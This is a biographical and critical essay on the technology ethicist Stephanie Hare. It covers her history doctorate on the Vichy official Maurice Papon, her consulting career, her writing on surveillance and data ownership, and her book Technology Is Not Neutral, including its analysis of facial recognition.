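# Stephanie Hare: from a doctorate in history to broadcasting on technology ethics

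## The history doctorate: Maurice Papon and the duty to obey

Stephanie Hare is an American researcher, author and broadcaster who works in the United Kingdom. Her main subject is technology ethics, which she treats as the study of how to create, use and invest in technology so that it does as much good and as little harm as possible. She trained as a historian and wrote her doctorate on a French official of the Second World War. She has worked for the consulting firm Accenture, for Oxford Analytica, which advises clients on political risk, and for the data-analysis company Palantir. She then became an independent writer, published the book *Technology Is Not Neutral*, and now comments regularly on radio and television.

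By Hare's account, she took a BA at the University of Illinois at Urbana-Champaign, with a year at the Sorbonne in Paris, and then an MSc and a PhD at the London School of Economics (LSE). She completed the PhD in the Department of International History in 2008. Her thesis was on Maurice Papon, who helped send Jews to their deaths under the German occupation, went on to a long career in the service of the French state, and stood trial at 87 for his wartime conduct. Papon said that he had done his duty, and Hare's thesis is about what that duty was.

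### Papon's career

In June 1942 Papon, then 31, became secretary-general of the prefecture of the Gironde, the department around Bordeaux. A prefecture is the office of the prefect, who represents the French central state in a department. The historian Robert Paxton, writing in The New York Review of Books in 1999, described the secretary-general as in effect the prefect's executive officer. German troops occupied Bordeaux, but the local administration answered to the Vichy regime, the French government that collaborated with Nazi Germany from 1940 to 1944.

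Papon's responsibilities included the prefecture's Service for Jewish Questions, which kept a register of Jews. When the Germans asked for deportations, the prefecture rounded up Jewish men, women and children and sent them to Drancy, a transit camp outside Paris, and trains took them from there to Auschwitz. Paxton stresses that Vichy had passed its own anti-Jewish statutes in October 1940 and June 1941, without German pressure, and had made lists of names and addresses. French officials had thus laid much of the groundwork by the time the deportations began in 1942. Papon's orders came from French superiors as well as from the occupier, which complicates any claim that he merely bowed to the Germans.

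Papon came through the post-war purge of collaborators unharmed. Before the occupation ended, he had made contact with Resistance leaders, who later vouched for him, according to History News Network's *France still haunted by Nazi past*. He then served as a prefect in Morocco and in Algeria, where army units within his jurisdiction tortured and summarily executed people. In 1958, during the Algerian War, which lasted until 1962, he became prefect of police in Paris. His officers there used harsh methods against the Algerian nationalist movement, and in 1961 they killed Algerians taking part in a demonstration.

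How many people the Paris police killed in 1961, and on whose orders, remained in dispute for decades. The researcher Jean-Luc Einaudi accused Papon of ordering the killing of 200 people, and Papon sued him for libel and lost. Statewatch's *France* recorded that during the case a former defence minister and the public prosecutor admitted that the police had killed "dozens", where the police had once claimed six deaths. Papon's loss did not amount to a finding that he gave such an order, and no criminal court tried him for the 1961 killings.

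Papon later entered parliament and was budget minister in Raymond Barre's government from 1978 to 1981. In May 1981, documents tying him to the deportations surfaced from the Bordeaux archives. RealClearHistory's *A Nazi Collaborator and Justice* (2017) credits the find to Michel Bergès, a young historian working there. Michel Slitinsky, who at seventeen had escaped the round-up that took the rest of his family in October 1942, was among the first to press charges.

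The case took another sixteen years to reach a courtroom, and by then the more senior suspects were dead. René Bousquet, Vichy's chief of police, was shot dead in 1993, shortly before his own trial. Papon's immediate superior, the regional prefect Maurice Sabatier, died before investigators could complete an indictment. Papon called himself a scapegoat, and Paxton finds the complaint somewhat plausible. Many officials in other prefectures had done comparable work and never faced a judge. Paxton also repeats a French editor's reply that a scapegoat can still be guilty.

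### What the courts decided

The trial opened in Bordeaux on 8 October 1997 and ran for just under six months, the longest criminal trial France had held. Papon was charged with complicity in crimes against humanity. France's highest appeals court, the Cour de Cassation, had ruled that January that the prosecution had to prove he actively assisted the Nazis' criminal action and knew it formed part of a concerted plan of persecution, but not that he believed in the plan.

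On 2 April 1998 the court found Papon guilty on two counts, for the arrest and detention of Jews whom the Germans then deported. It acquitted him on the third, complicity in their murder at Auschwitz, and sentenced him to ten years, half what the prosecution had asked for. The difference between the verdicts depended on what Papon had known. He testified that his assistant had found out in August 1942 that the Jews collected at Drancy were leaving France. Nobody produced evidence that he had learned more or tried to. In Paxton's reading, the jury accepted that he could not be said to have known about the extermination camps, but held that the convoys were warning enough because they included many children and other people who could not have been going to work.

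Accounts of the number of victims differ, partly because they count different things. Paxton says the prefecture rounded up 1,560 Jews and sent them from Bordeaux to Drancy. Swissinfo's *Papon* gives 1,590 and RealClearHistory 1,690, and both mistakenly attach the figure to the conviction. The Council of State's *CE, Ass. Case Papon* (2002) is a better source, because France's highest administrative court was bound by the criminal court's findings of fact. Eleven convoys left the Gironde between July 1942 and June 1944. The criminal court held Papon responsible for four of them, and for active assistance in the arrest and internment of 76 people, all of whom died at Auschwitz.

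In October 1999, days before his appeal, Papon fled to Switzerland. The Swiss found him in a hotel in Gstaad under a borrowed name and expelled him the next day. He entered Fresnes prison, near Paris, on 22 October and was released in September 2002 because of ill health.

In the Council of State case, Papon wanted the state to pay the money he owed. The Bordeaux court had ordered him to pay 4.72 million francs (about €720,000) to the victims' families and others who had joined the prosecution as civil parties. Under French law, the state pays in full if the harm comes entirely from a fault of the public service. The official pays in full if it comes entirely from a personal fault that can be separated from his functions. If both kinds of fault contributed, the court divides the amount between the state and the official.

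Papon argued that he had obeyed his superiors and acted under German coercion. The judges rejected this on the facts. He had accepted direct authority over the Service for Jewish Questions, although his post did not require it. On his own initiative, he had gone beyond his instructions to make the searches and arrests as fast and efficient as possible. He had also worked to make the four convoys as large as he could, in particular by making sure they included children living with foster families after their parents had been deported. The judges called this inexcusable. But they also found the administration at fault, independently of Papon's actions, because it had created the internment camp at Mérignac, kept the register and ordered the police to take part. They split the damages equally between Papon and the administration.

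This refutes Papon's excuse but does not quite settle the general question. The judges found that he did more than his orders demanded, so they did not need to say how responsible an official would be if he did only what he was ordered to do. On that harder case, the law since the Nuremberg trials is firm that obedience is no defence, but it gives little guidance on what the official should have done at the time. When the charges first surfaced in 1981, Papon asked a "jury of honour" of senior Resistance figures to review his record. They concluded that he had helped the Resistance, but that he should have resigned in July 1942. Papon replied that resigning was cowardly, and that a decent man stayed at his desk to soften what he could. The historian François Bédarida, quoted in Nancy Wood's *Memory on Trial in Contemporary France* (1999), wanted societies to go further and define a duty to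 disobey certain orders. Wood worried about how such a principle, however sound for the future, fitted a court whose task was to judge particular acts in the past.

### The thesis

Hare studied the case as a historian, after the verdict. In *Duty, death and the Republic* (2008), she follows Papon's career from his arrival at the Bordeaux prefecture in 1942, through his postings in North Africa, to 1962, when the Algerian War ended and he was running the Paris police. According to the abstract, he saw himself as a loyal civil servant who was simply doing his duty. Hare sets out to test that view by examining his relations with the state, his actions and the circumstances in which he took them. She portrays both Papon and the state that employed him, and assesses what each understood by a civil servant's duty to obey.

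The choice of period matters because German pressure can be offered as an explanation for almost everything in a trial about 1942 to 1944. Papon was not working under German occupation in Algeria, or in Paris in 1961. If he gave the same account of himself under Vichy and under the republics that followed, either it reflects how French officials understood their job or it is a formula he used whenever someone challenged him. A historian can use twenty years of his career to try to tell which, but the criminal court was confined to the indictment. Richard Vinen, a historian of modern France, also questioned the trial's limits soon after the verdict, asking in *Papon in Perspective* whether Papon had faced the right charge.

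Hare also portrays the state that employed Papon. Like the Council of State when it divided the damages, she does not consider his conduct alone. The abstract gives no verdict on either party, so it does not show that she thinks the system made him do it.

A biography of one official cannot show how typical his career was, and France had ninety prefectures. Studies of the administration as a whole, such as the work of the historian Laurent Joly, can better show this. In *Anything but civil*, Joly described to Antoine Perraud how public servants became tools of the persecution.

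### Interviewing a convicted man

Unusually, Hare was able to interview the subject of her thesis at length, in a series of interviews between Papon's release in September 2002 and his death in February 2007. He had already published a book in his own defence in 1999, *La vérité n'intéressait personne* ("The truth interested no one"), which the Mémorial de la Shoah (2023), the Holocaust memorial in Paris, lists among works by his supporters. As far as anyone could tell, prison had not changed his story, and he had every reason to use the interviews, since Hare's thesis would spread it further.

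Historians have long argued about the value of such testimony. *Testimonies in Historiography and Oral History* (Saupe and Roche, 2023) reviews the debate, including whether victims' testimony has a moral authenticity that perpetrators' lacks, and whether the eyewitness is by nature the historian's enemy. The value of testimony depends on what the historian wants to know. Papon's recollections sixty years later, after a trial and a book, are poor evidence of what he did in the summer of 1942, but he is about the best witness there is to what he thought a civil servant owed the state, and even his evasions are evidence of that. Hare was largely asking what he thought he owed the state, though she could not answer that without also establishing what he did.

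Papon claimed to have been a minor figure in the prefecture, a mere *porte-plume* who wrote what others decided. At the trial, the prosecution showed on screen a letter in which he told the police commander to report the results of his work, after which Papon would send full instructions for the transfer to Drancy. The letter is hard to reconcile with his claim, although Paxton notes that documents this direct were rare.

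Papon's Resistance record needs similar care, because the documents have to be questioned as closely as his testimony. In 1958 a ministry officially recognised him as a "correspondent" of Jade-Amicol, an intelligence network with links to the British. That recognition supports his account, but the authorities had turned down two earlier applications, and by the time of the third he was prefect of police in Paris.

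A Vichy-era assessment, which The Independent's *The destructive effect of `deformation professionnelle'* quotes, praised Papon as a good negotiator but called him "usually very evasive" on sensitive matters and said that he hid behind his chief, Sabatier. This could support his claim to have been a subordinate, but it reads at least as naturally as a description of the habit he showed in Bordeaux fifty-five years later.

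Sources from the middle of Papon's career would help most, because he produced them before he had a trial to prepare for. In January 1960, as prefect of police, Papon (1960) lectured on *La fonction publique dans la Nation* (the civil service in the nation) at the French institute for higher defence studies. In a talk there in May 1961, according to Contretemps, he compared Paris to a living person who needed surgery when gentler treatment had failed. That comparison makes it harder to see him as a functionary who only passed on instructions.

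Papon also received the political scientist Ethan Hollander, who interviewed him in 2004 and recounts this in *The Banality of Judgment*. Hollander was then a graduate student in California working on hierarchy between states, and he says in *Interview With a Nazi War Criminal* (2020) that he came from a Jewish family with Holocaust survivors in it. He and Hare had different questions, so comparing their interviews, if both sets are available, would help anyone trying to separate what Papon believed from what he had rehearsed.

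A former teacher of Hare's wrote in ThinkScotland's *Marshal Petain Stamps Red Square* (2021) that Papon had left her his diaries and papers, that she had hours of taped interviews, and that a biography she had once promised remained unwritten. This is an aside in an essay on another subject, so it is weak evidence of a bequest. If it is true, though, some of the most interesting evidence on Papon is in private hands, and other historians cannot easily check Hare's interpretation of it. Papon would also have chosen his own historian, which is a reason to be cautious about the material, though not a criticism of her.

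Historians were divided over whether to testify at Papon's trial. Henry Rousso, who directed a leading French institute for contemporary history, refused on ethical grounds, as Times Higher Education's *Historians in war trial row* (1997) reported, while Paxton agreed to appear as an expert witness. Hare did not face this choice because she was working after the verdict, when no one's sentence depended on her findings.

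Hare also held the Alistair Horne Visiting Fellowship at St Antony's College, Oxford. Her biography gives no date or project for it. Horne founded a research fellowship in modern history at the college in 1969. He also wrote *A Savage War of Peace*, a well-known history of the Algerian War, so his work closely fits the period she studied.

Hare later spoke as a historian on the BBC World Service about her interviews with Papon. The presenter Louise Hidalgo interviewed her for *The Trial of Maurice Papon*, an episode of *Witness History* broadcast on 12 May 2017. The series tells past events through people with first-hand knowledge of them. The programme page introduced Hare as an "American academic", although by then she had also worked well outside the university.

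## Consulting, political risk and Palantir

Outside the university, Hare was a consultant at Accenture, a senior analyst at Oxford Analytica, a strategist at Palantir and a principal director at Accenture Research, probably in that order. Her biographies give no dates for these posts, so most of the order is inference.

The evidence for the order of these jobs is Everyone TV's *Stephanie Hare* (2021), a speaker profile that lists Accenture Research first and the consultant's job last. Such lists usually run from newest to oldest. CogX's *Stephanie Hare* lists the same jobs in the same order and in nearly the same words. Both profiles probably draw on a text that Hare supplied, so the second adds little evidence.

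Interviewers in 2023 credited her with 25 years of work in technology and problem solving, which would mean she started in about 1998, ten years before she finished her doctorate. Of the four jobs, only the consulting job at Accenture plausibly fits that early. (The company was called Andersen Consulting until 2001.) Everyone TV places the Oxford fellowship after the PhD, so in 2008 or later. Oxford Analytica is also based in Oxford, and she may have gone from one to the other, but this is a guess based only on their location.

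There is slightly more evidence for her later posts. Hare (2016) signed *U.S. Technology Companies, Sovereign States, and the Battle Over Data Protection*, a short summary of a journal article, as "Independent Scholar". That suggests she was between employers in autumn 2016, though she may have been writing in a private capacity. me.sh's *Stephanie Hare*, an aggregated profile and a weak source, lists her as self-employed from May 2018. If both are right, she had left Palantir by autumn 2016 and spent at most about a year and a half at Accenture Research.

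Her duties are just as thinly documented. According to the Law Society of Scotland's *Dr Stephanie Hare*, she was an analyst and consultant in technology, business and political risk, and advised senior decision-makers in governments and the private sector. The booking agent Speakers Associates adds, on its own page titled *Dr Stephanie Hare*, that she covered Western Europe at Oxford Analytica. The agent also calls her an "operator" because of her time at Accenture and Palantir. That seems generous, since her job titles suggest she did more advising and research than running a business.

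### What the firms do

Accenture sells consulting, technology and outsourcing services to large organisations. It has said that its in-house research arm, Accenture Research, has 300 researchers and analysts in 20 countries, who publish hundreds of reports and articles a year. Of Hare's four posts, the one at Accenture Research looks closest to her later independent writing.

Oxford Analytica sells political risk analysis, which is advice on how political events may affect a client's plans. Its main product is the Daily Brief, published every business day. Its briefing *Hollande victory will force EU to recalibrate policy* is a typical example from Hare's region. François Hollande won the French presidency in May 2012 after campaigning against austerity. The briefing covered the search for growth and whether the EU would retreat from its spending cuts, which a bank holding French or Italian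 bonds would want to know.

Oxford Analytica's *Debt dynamics show exit path from euro-area crisis* is more technical. It covers deficits, market conditions and possible stabilising factors, reviews Belgium, Ireland, Greece, Portugal, Italy and Spain, and identifies the winners and losers. Neither briefing has a byline, so they illustrate the kind of work a Western Europe analyst did there, not what Hare herself thought about France or the euro.

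Palantir, which GovConWire's *Accenture Vet Lauren Friedman Stat Named to Palantir Board* describes as an "analytics software provider", sells to government agencies and companies. Hare's website, *Stephanie Hare*, gives only the firm's name, and the fuller biographies add only her title, strategist. Since Palantir has worked for US intelligence agencies, it would be interesting to know whether she joined before or after the event that she says changed her mind about technology companies, but the biographies are undated.

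### The Snowden disclosures

That event came in the summer of 2013, when Edward Snowden, an employee of the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton, leaked classified information about his work for the US National Security Agency (NSA) to newspapers. He then fled to Hong Kong, as Determann recounts in the *Hastings Constitutional Law Quarterly*, and eventually found refuge in Russia.

Two of the programmes he exposed depended on private companies. Eoyang explains that Prism let the government obtain the content of international communications stored by firms such as Google, Facebook and Skype if the messages went to or from an approved surveillance target. Upstream gave it access to email and voice traffic on the fibre-optic cables of carriers such as AT&T. Both programmes targeted foreigners abroad, but they could also collect the messages of Americans who wrote to a target. The NSA also gathered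 records of Americans' phone calls in bulk under a separate programme.

Hare later called this her "consciousness raising moment". She had known that the police tapped phones, but it had not occurred to her that the government would use Yahoo, Google and Facebook in the same way, or that it would do so to Americans. As an American, she felt that it had crossed a line. The executives' position struck her as much as the spying did, because the government could order them to cooperate and threaten them if they even spoke about it. She acknowledged that she might have been naive.

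Hare was right that the government compelled companies to cooperate. Yahoo had contested an order before the secret court that supervises foreign-intelligence surveillance, and in 2008 the government threatened to fine it $250,000 a day if it kept refusing. Yahoo lost and complied, and the public learned of the threat only in 2014. Her description of the companies as "complicit" in the security apparatus is harder to judge. Google and Yahoo were carrying out surveillance orders, but documents that newspapers published in October 2013 showed that the NSA was also copying traffic between their data centres abroad. Both companies said they had given it no such access.

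Hare recalled that in arguments with colleagues she heard countless times, "We don't do politics, we're just here to make money". She answered that a company does politics every day, and that declaring itself neutral is also a political statement. By her account, the arguments in her book *Technology Is Not Neutral* grew out of these disputes. She did not say at which firm they took place.

Her colleagues are partly right. Nobody elects a technology company, and a company that tries to stay apolitical may only mean that it will not use its control over customers' data to pursue its own aims. But that gives a manager no guidance when a government orders the company to hand over data, since complying helps that government and refusing obstructs it. For a company with customers in many countries, obeying one state's law may also mean breaking another's. Hare's argument is strong in these cases.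 It is less persuasive for a firm from which no government wants anything, because calling everything such a firm does political leaves the word with little meaning.

### "For Your Eyes Only"

In *For your eyes only*, an article in the management journal *Business Horizons*, Hare (2016) starts by asking who owns the data in people's emails, messages and calls, who should be able to see it, and which uses of it are acceptable. According to the abstract, US technology companies and national security forces were fighting over the answers. States were trying to get at customer data, and the companies were adopting "corporate foreign policies" in response. Hare thought the struggle could change the companies' business models and possibly destroy them, and she expected the European Union to determine the outcome within the next few years.

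The phrase "corporate foreign policy" was already in use. HuffPost UK's *US Surveillance Controversy Underlines Importance of Corporate Foreign Policy* uses it to mean coordinating a company's dealings with the outside world, from media relations to risk management. Energy and mining companies had faced difficult governments for decades. The idea was a natural one for someone from political risk to pick up, because the analyst tells a company what a government may do, and the company then needs a policy for responding.

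The abstract names no companies and contains no advice to managers. Hare's later remarks suggest what she thought managers needed. She said in 2023 that most people start a company to sell a product, then find that they need a policy and a legal team to understand their obligations. They also have to tell customers plainly that their data will go to advertisers, researchers and the government.

Her interviewers that year said the article had become a case study for the *Harvard Business Review*. They probably meant that Harvard's publishing arm sells it to business schools, as it does other *Business Horizons* articles, alongside its own teaching cases. That would make it classroom reading rather than a case that Harvard commissioned or published in the *Review*.

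Her warning about business models followed an October 2015 ruling in which the EU's highest court struck down Safe Harbour, the arrangement under which thousands of American companies moved Europeans' personal data to the United States. The complaint that led to the ruling relied on the Snowden disclosures. Companies such as Google and Facebook depended on these transfers, so the threat was real. But "destroy" was too strong, because many companies switched to standard contract clauses that the European Commission had approved.

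### What companies could lawfully refuse

A company can have a foreign policy only to the extent that it can refuse government demands. *What the U.S. Government Wants from Tech Firms* (2016), from the Washington think tank CNAS, described the choice as "comply or fight". How far a company could legally fight depended on what the government was asking for.

If the government ordered the company to hand over a foreign intelligence target's stored messages, the company could do little except ask the surveillance court to set the order aside. Yahoo had tried this, but it lost and had to comply.

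Demands that a company build something new were more open to challenge. Early in 2016 a federal court ordered Apple to help the FBI get into a dead terrorist's locked iPhone in San Bernardino, California, which meant writing software to defeat the phone's protections. *Protecting corporate intellectual property* (Crowley and Johnstone, 2016), published in *Business Horizons*, noted that the order relied on a 227-year-old statute. Apple refused and challenged the order in court. The FBI then got in by other means, and the government dropped the case before the court ruled on Apple's challenge.

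Yahoo, by contrast, had complied with a court order in 2015. It altered its spam filter to catch emails containing a string of characters associated with a foreign terrorist organisation, and delivered them to the government. After the press revealed this in October 2016, Microsoft, Google and Apple all announced that they would fight such an order if they received one, CNAS reported.

Companies could also cite the location of data as a reason to refuse requests for it. Microsoft declined to hand over emails stored in Ireland, arguing that US investigators should go through the Irish authorities. The Justice Department objected that this was slow and burdensome, although Ireland had offered to help. In July 2016 a federal appeals court sided with Microsoft and held that the US statute did not reach data on foreign servers. When Hare's article appeared, a company could therefore lawfully refuse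 to hand over data because it was in Europe, at least in the courts bound by that ruling. The government appealed, and the Supreme Court heard the case on 27 February 2018, as the legal scholar Andrew Keane Woods records. Weeks later, and less than two years after the appeals court's ruling, Congress ended this defence by passing the CLOUD Act. According to CSIS's *The CLOUD Act and Transatlantic Trust*, the act confirmed that US providers must answer lawful requests wherever they keep the data.

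The most effective way for a company to refuse was to design its devices with encryption and keep no key, so that it had nothing to hand over. No US statute obliged phone makers to keep a key. James Comey, then director of the FBI, said in March 2017 that the bureau had been unable to open about 1,200 of the devices it received in the last quarter of 2016.

Companies therefore had some freedom to act, mostly in how they designed products, where they stored data and which orders they challenged in court. They did not necessarily use it to benefit their customers. A contributor to IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2016) argued that all the major technology companies had chosen profit over privacy, and could name only one firm, the small email provider Lavabit, that had shut down instead. That standard is harsh, since closing Google would not have protected existing emails from an order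 already served, but the criticism is a useful check on how the companies describe themselves.

Apple's conduct abroad is harder to explain as a matter of principle. Opinio Juris' *The Corporate Joust with Morality* (2016) defended Apple's refusal, arguing that if Washington could force it to unlock a phone, repressive governments would demand the same and use it against dissidents. A year later Holt (2017), in *What Happened to Apple's Moral Backbone?*, contrasted that stand with Apple's behaviour in China. The government there had begun, without needing an American precedent, to require licences for apps that let people get around its internet censorship, and Apple removed unlicensed ones from its Chinese store. In a separate essay, Woods argues more generally that internet firms act strategically and may appease one state while challenging another. He also expects hardware makers to behave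 differently from firms that sell data services.

None of this contradicts Hare's term "foreign policy", because states also pursue their interests and make exceptions for powerful neighbours. In her abstract, Hare presents the companies as protecting a business model and doesn't claim that they were acting on conscience. But the term overstates the companies' power in one respect, because a company that loses in court has to obey or leave, whereas a state can refuse another state's order outright.

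Her forecast about the European Union came partly true. EU data protection law, with fines of up to 4 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover, took effect in May 2018, and in July 2020 the EU's highest court struck down the successor to Safe Harbour as well. But the US Congress settled the dispute over emails stored abroad by passing the CLOUD Act, which European officials took as an intrusion on their sovereignty. Ten years after Hare's article, *The National Security Internet* (Chander, 2026) describes governments that want personal data kept on local servers run by local companies, out of reach of foreign courts. Hare had written about American companies holding off states that wanted their data, and many of those states would now prefer that American companies did not hold the data at all. The United States now puts up barriers of its own, and Chander's cases include TikTok and the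 "rip and replace" programme, which pays for the removal of Chinese telecoms equipment.

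## Independent research and the book Technology Is Not Neutral

Hare left her last employer and began working for herself in 2018, most likely in May. The month comes from the aggregated profile on me.sh, but better evidence is consistent with it. She gave a seminar at an Oxford research centre on 24 October 2018, and the Centre for Technology and Global Affairs' *Stephanie Hare Discusses AI and Ethics* describes her as an independent researcher, commentator and consultant. In *Stephanie Hare on the 'wicked problem' of technology ethics*, an interview with the sharing-economy newsletter Oversharing, Hare dated her last job to 2017 and 2018.

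The booking agency Champions Speakers also dates her earlier jobs, placing her at Accenture from 2000, Oxford Analytica from 2010, Palantir from 2015 and Accenture again from 2017. These dates support the order inferred from her other biographies, and Hare also told Oversharing that she started in technology in 2000. If the Palantir date is right, she joined the company about two years after the Snowden disclosures, so the shock she later described did not make her leave the industry immediately.

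Hare said she went independent because she wanted to speak in public. She told Oversharing that nobody at any company she had worked for discussed technology ethics. People who work on technology ethics inside a company sign non-disclosure agreements, and a code forbids civil servants to talk, so either would have to become a whistleblower to warn anyone.

### Bodies as data

Her first subject as an independent writer was biometrics, the measurement of bodies to identify people. In July 2018 Project Syndicate, which distributes commentary to newspapers worldwide, published *Our bodies or ourselves*, an article she wrote with Anne-Marie Slaughter, the head of the think tank New America. The article opens with the case for biometrics. India's Aadhaar system had recorded the irises, fingerprints and faces of more than a billion people. Its creator, Nandan Nilekani, credited it with saving the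 government about $9 billion by removing duplicate and false names from benefit lists. For poor people in unmapped villages and slums, it could also be the first official proof that they existed.

Slaughter and Hare then turned to what states do with such records. American law enforcement databases held the faces of more than 117 million adults, nearly half the adult population. British police stored facial images of 12.5 million people, hundreds of thousands of whom were not guilty of any crime. Slaughter and Hare thought this changed the citizen's standing. They took the phrase "unconvicted persons", used by former home secretary Amber Rudd, to mean people whom the state had not found guilty yet.

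Their other argument is that a stolen fingerprint, unlike a stolen card number, can't be replaced. When someone steals a card number, the bank usually bears the loss and issues a new one, which may be why years of huge data breaches had changed so little. Companies could also combine biometrics with financial and social data and feed them to algorithms that refuse people loans, insurance or jobs without their knowledge.

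The point about fingerprints is sound, but their main example does not demonstrate it. Reporters at The Tribune, an Indian newspaper, had paid 500 rupees (just under $8) for a login that opened every Aadhaar holder's name, address, photo, phone number and email. That was a serious failure of access control, but the exposed data included no fingerprints or iris scans. Slaughter and Hare also overstated the law when they wrote that obliging Indians to use Aadhaar had become illegal in 2017. India's Supreme Court recognised a right to privacy that year, but it ruled on Aadhaar itself only in September 2018, two months after the article. The court upheld the scheme for welfare payments and tax, but struck down the requirement to use it for bank accounts and phone contracts.

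Hare continued to work on the subject in 2019. In a talk that Adams reported in *Sacrificing Freedom in the Name of Safety*, she distinguished "first-generation" biometrics such as fingerprints and DNA, which mainly the police had used, from a second generation that includes faces, voices and typing patterns. The law had hardly covered the second generation. Britain's Biometrics Commissioner, Paul Wiles, agreed, telling Hare in an interview for the BBC World Service that the new technologies needed a legislative framework and that the government's strategy did not propose one.

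### The book and its method

A festival biography from HowTheLightGetsIn announced Hare's book as *Technology Ethics*, but it was published on 22 February 2022 as *Technology Is Not Neutral: A Short Guide to Technology Ethics*. Hare told Oversharing that she was tired of writers who work through a hard topic only to conclude that it is complicated, when readers have to decide whether to build, fund or buy the technology. The title forced her to take a side. She cheerfully admitted that it also meant hostile reviewers would have to repeat her argument whenever they named the book.

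The book's central question, which Hare also uses to define the whole field, is how to "maximise benefits and minimise harms". Business of Software's *Book Review*, from the organisers of a conference where she was about to speak, traces this wording to utilitarianism, the theory that the best action is the one with the best total outcome. It also gives the standard objection that a product good for 80 per cent of humanity may still be bad for 1.6 billion people.

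Hare's method makes it harder to overlook those people. She uses six branches of philosophy to ask different kinds of questions about a technology. Metaphysics deals with what the technology is and what it is for, epistemology with how anyone can find out about it, and logic with whether people's conclusions about it follow. Political philosophy deals with who gains power over whom. Aesthetics, usually the study of beauty, here covers what the technology is like to experience. Ethics, which comes last, deals with whether it is good or bad.

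The book also lists questions for people who build or buy technology to ask themselves. Hare compiled them over her working life. In her 2023 interview with Mike and Jas Breslin for a law librarians' journal, she said the first step was to get clear about what the team is trying to do and what is in and out of scope. Someone launching a website, for example, would ask whether disabled people can use it, and Hare points to the British government's design guidance for the answer. Teams have to come back to the list because the technology and people's values change.

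### Facial recognition, question by question

The longer worked example is facial recognition. London Publishing Partnership's contents list for *Technology is Not Neutral* shows that Hare takes the six branches in turn, and her interviews and later events in Britain help illustrate what each one reveals.

Facial recognition software compares an image of a face with stored ones. Hare told Oversharing that most people encounter it when they unlock a phone and do not realise that someone can also use it to identify them in real time. In the book she observes that people can leave their phone at home but not their face.

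People often can't find out that facial recognition is being used unless the operator chooses to tell them. In August 2019 the developers of the 67-acre King's Cross site in London wrote to the mayor that they were rolling out an upgraded system to spot "flagged" individuals. They dropped the plan soon afterwards, according to City AM's *King's Cross ditches facial recognition technology after watchdog savaged plans*. The American company Clearview AI had reportedly collected more than 20 billion facial images from the internet by 2022, mostly without the knowledge of the people in them. Hare thinks lawmakers had other priorities, and she does not accept ignorance as an excuse for them because American scholars had already explained how the technology works.

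The logic question, how we know what we know, is largely about error rates. Hare stresses that these systems have a record of misidentifying people with darker skin, and that American police had already made several wrongful arrests as a result. Even a low error rate can produce more false alerts than correct ones. Suppose cameras scan 10,000 passers-by, five of whom are wanted, and the software catches all five but wrongly flags one in every thousand of the others. The police get five correct alerts and about ten false ones, so if they stop everyone flagged, about two in three of those stopped are innocent. If the software errs more often on one group, members of that group are more likely to be stopped by mistake.

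*Can facial recognition tech be stopped*, in The Spectator, recounts a small, clear example of power from a Metropolitan Police trial in London. A man covered his face to avoid the cameras, and officers ordered him to show it and fined him £90 for disorderly conduct. Hare's example in the book is Uber, which asked drivers for selfies at the start of a shift to verify their identity. Employers tend to introduce such checks as voluntary, she said, but at some point they become compulsory. She would rather see more monitoring of chief executives and senior officials, who can do far more damage.

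The Uber case also shows why experience should be a separate question. A phone owner and an Uber driver both point a camera at their face, but the driver does it to get paid.

Hare does not say in the book whether facial recognition is good or bad. She asks where to draw the line and deliberately leaves the question open, as Taylor (2022) points out in *Book review*. Instead, she offers the framework as a way to think about who draws the line and how to test whether it is in the right place. This seems at odds with her complaint about writers who won't commit themselves. She was blunter when she told Oversharing that relying on people's consent had failed and that the law should simply forbid some uses. She also put biometrics in the same category as AI weapons and genetic engineering. Regulators in several countries had ordered Clearview to delete its data, but she thought this came too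 late because the company had already used the images to build its tool.

British law has since moved partly against Hare. In March 2024 she published *Facial recognition endangers us all without a clear legal basis* in Computer Weekly. In April 2026 the High Court ruled that the Metropolitan Police's current use of live facial recognition was lawful and proportionate, according to UnHerd (2026). But the police were still working only under general data protection and human rights law, and the government was consulting on a specific statute. *The rise of facial recognition policing* (Wilding, 2026) describes how police mistakenly arrested Alvi Choudhury, a software engineer from Southampton, that January over a burglary more than 100 miles away in Milton Keynes. Most of Hare's six questions are about how well a practice works, which a court doesn't have to establish to find it lawful.

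Her other case study covers technology used in the Covid-19 pandemic: immunity passports, apps that alerted people who had been near an infected person, QR code check-ins, and vaccine passports for domestic use. Governments introduced these tools to protect people, so they test her view that good intentions are not enough.

### Who answers for a tool

Hare thinks many people share responsibility for what a technology does. She told the Breslins that even the person who makes a chip should think about what the finished device will do. In the book, she follows a product through the stages of venture funding and shows that people at each stage could object. Someone who declares no interest in the matter becomes, in her phrase, a cog in someone else's machine. A computing-ethics course at Stanford gives students a similar question to ask about each invention: "What am I enabling others to do?"

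Hare sets out the opposing view in the book. Demis Hassabis, co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, and Werner Vogels, Amazon's technology chief, both argue broadly that people can use the same technology for good or bad ends. The chess champion Garry Kasparov compared "ethical AI" to "ethical electricity".

A philosopher can make the case for neutrality more rigorously. Holding a value means wanting something or judging it worth having, and only a being with a mind can do that, so a camera cannot hold values. The same face-matching software can find a lost child or a dissident without any change to its code. Only the user's purpose differs, so the user should take the praise or the blame. This view also has the practical advantage of stopping people from blaming their tools for what they chose to do.

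Most of this is true, and Hare can accept it, but the last step doesn't follow. A camera's lack of wishes doesn't mean that only its user made a choice. At a panel reported by the Berkman Klein Center (2019), the political theorist Danielle Allen said that every technology is a designed solution to a problem, and that somebody decided which problem to solve and what to optimise. In facial recognition, somebody has to set how close a resemblance counts as a match. A looser setting catches more wanted people but also stops more innocent ones. No setting avoids this trade-off, and a supplier that ships a default has made the choice before any officer switches the system on. Hare's own evidence includes the writer Caroline Criado Perez's work on how speech recognition makes more errors with women's voices, a flaw that a doctor dictating notes in an emergency room did not choose.

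Hare defeats the claim that users alone are responsible, but she does not show that objects themselves have values, and one of her own examples suggests she doesn't believe they do. She writes that a hermit crab's use of another animal's shell is neutral because the crab acts on its genes and is not responsible. On that account, neutrality depends on whether a responsible agent is involved. Her opponents think something close to this, but disagree with her about how many agents to count.

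The chip maker is Hare's hardest case. The same chip may go into a hearing aid or a missile, and its maker may be unable to know which. Kasparov's comparison with electricity fits this case fairly well. Hare asks only that the chip maker think about the end use, which is a modest duty compared with sharing responsibility for the result. Each person's share of responsibility ought to depend on what they could foresee and change. Clearview, which knows who its customers are, would then have a large share and most chip makers a small one. Otherwise, a company could spread the blame among so many people that nobody was held responsible.

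### Reception

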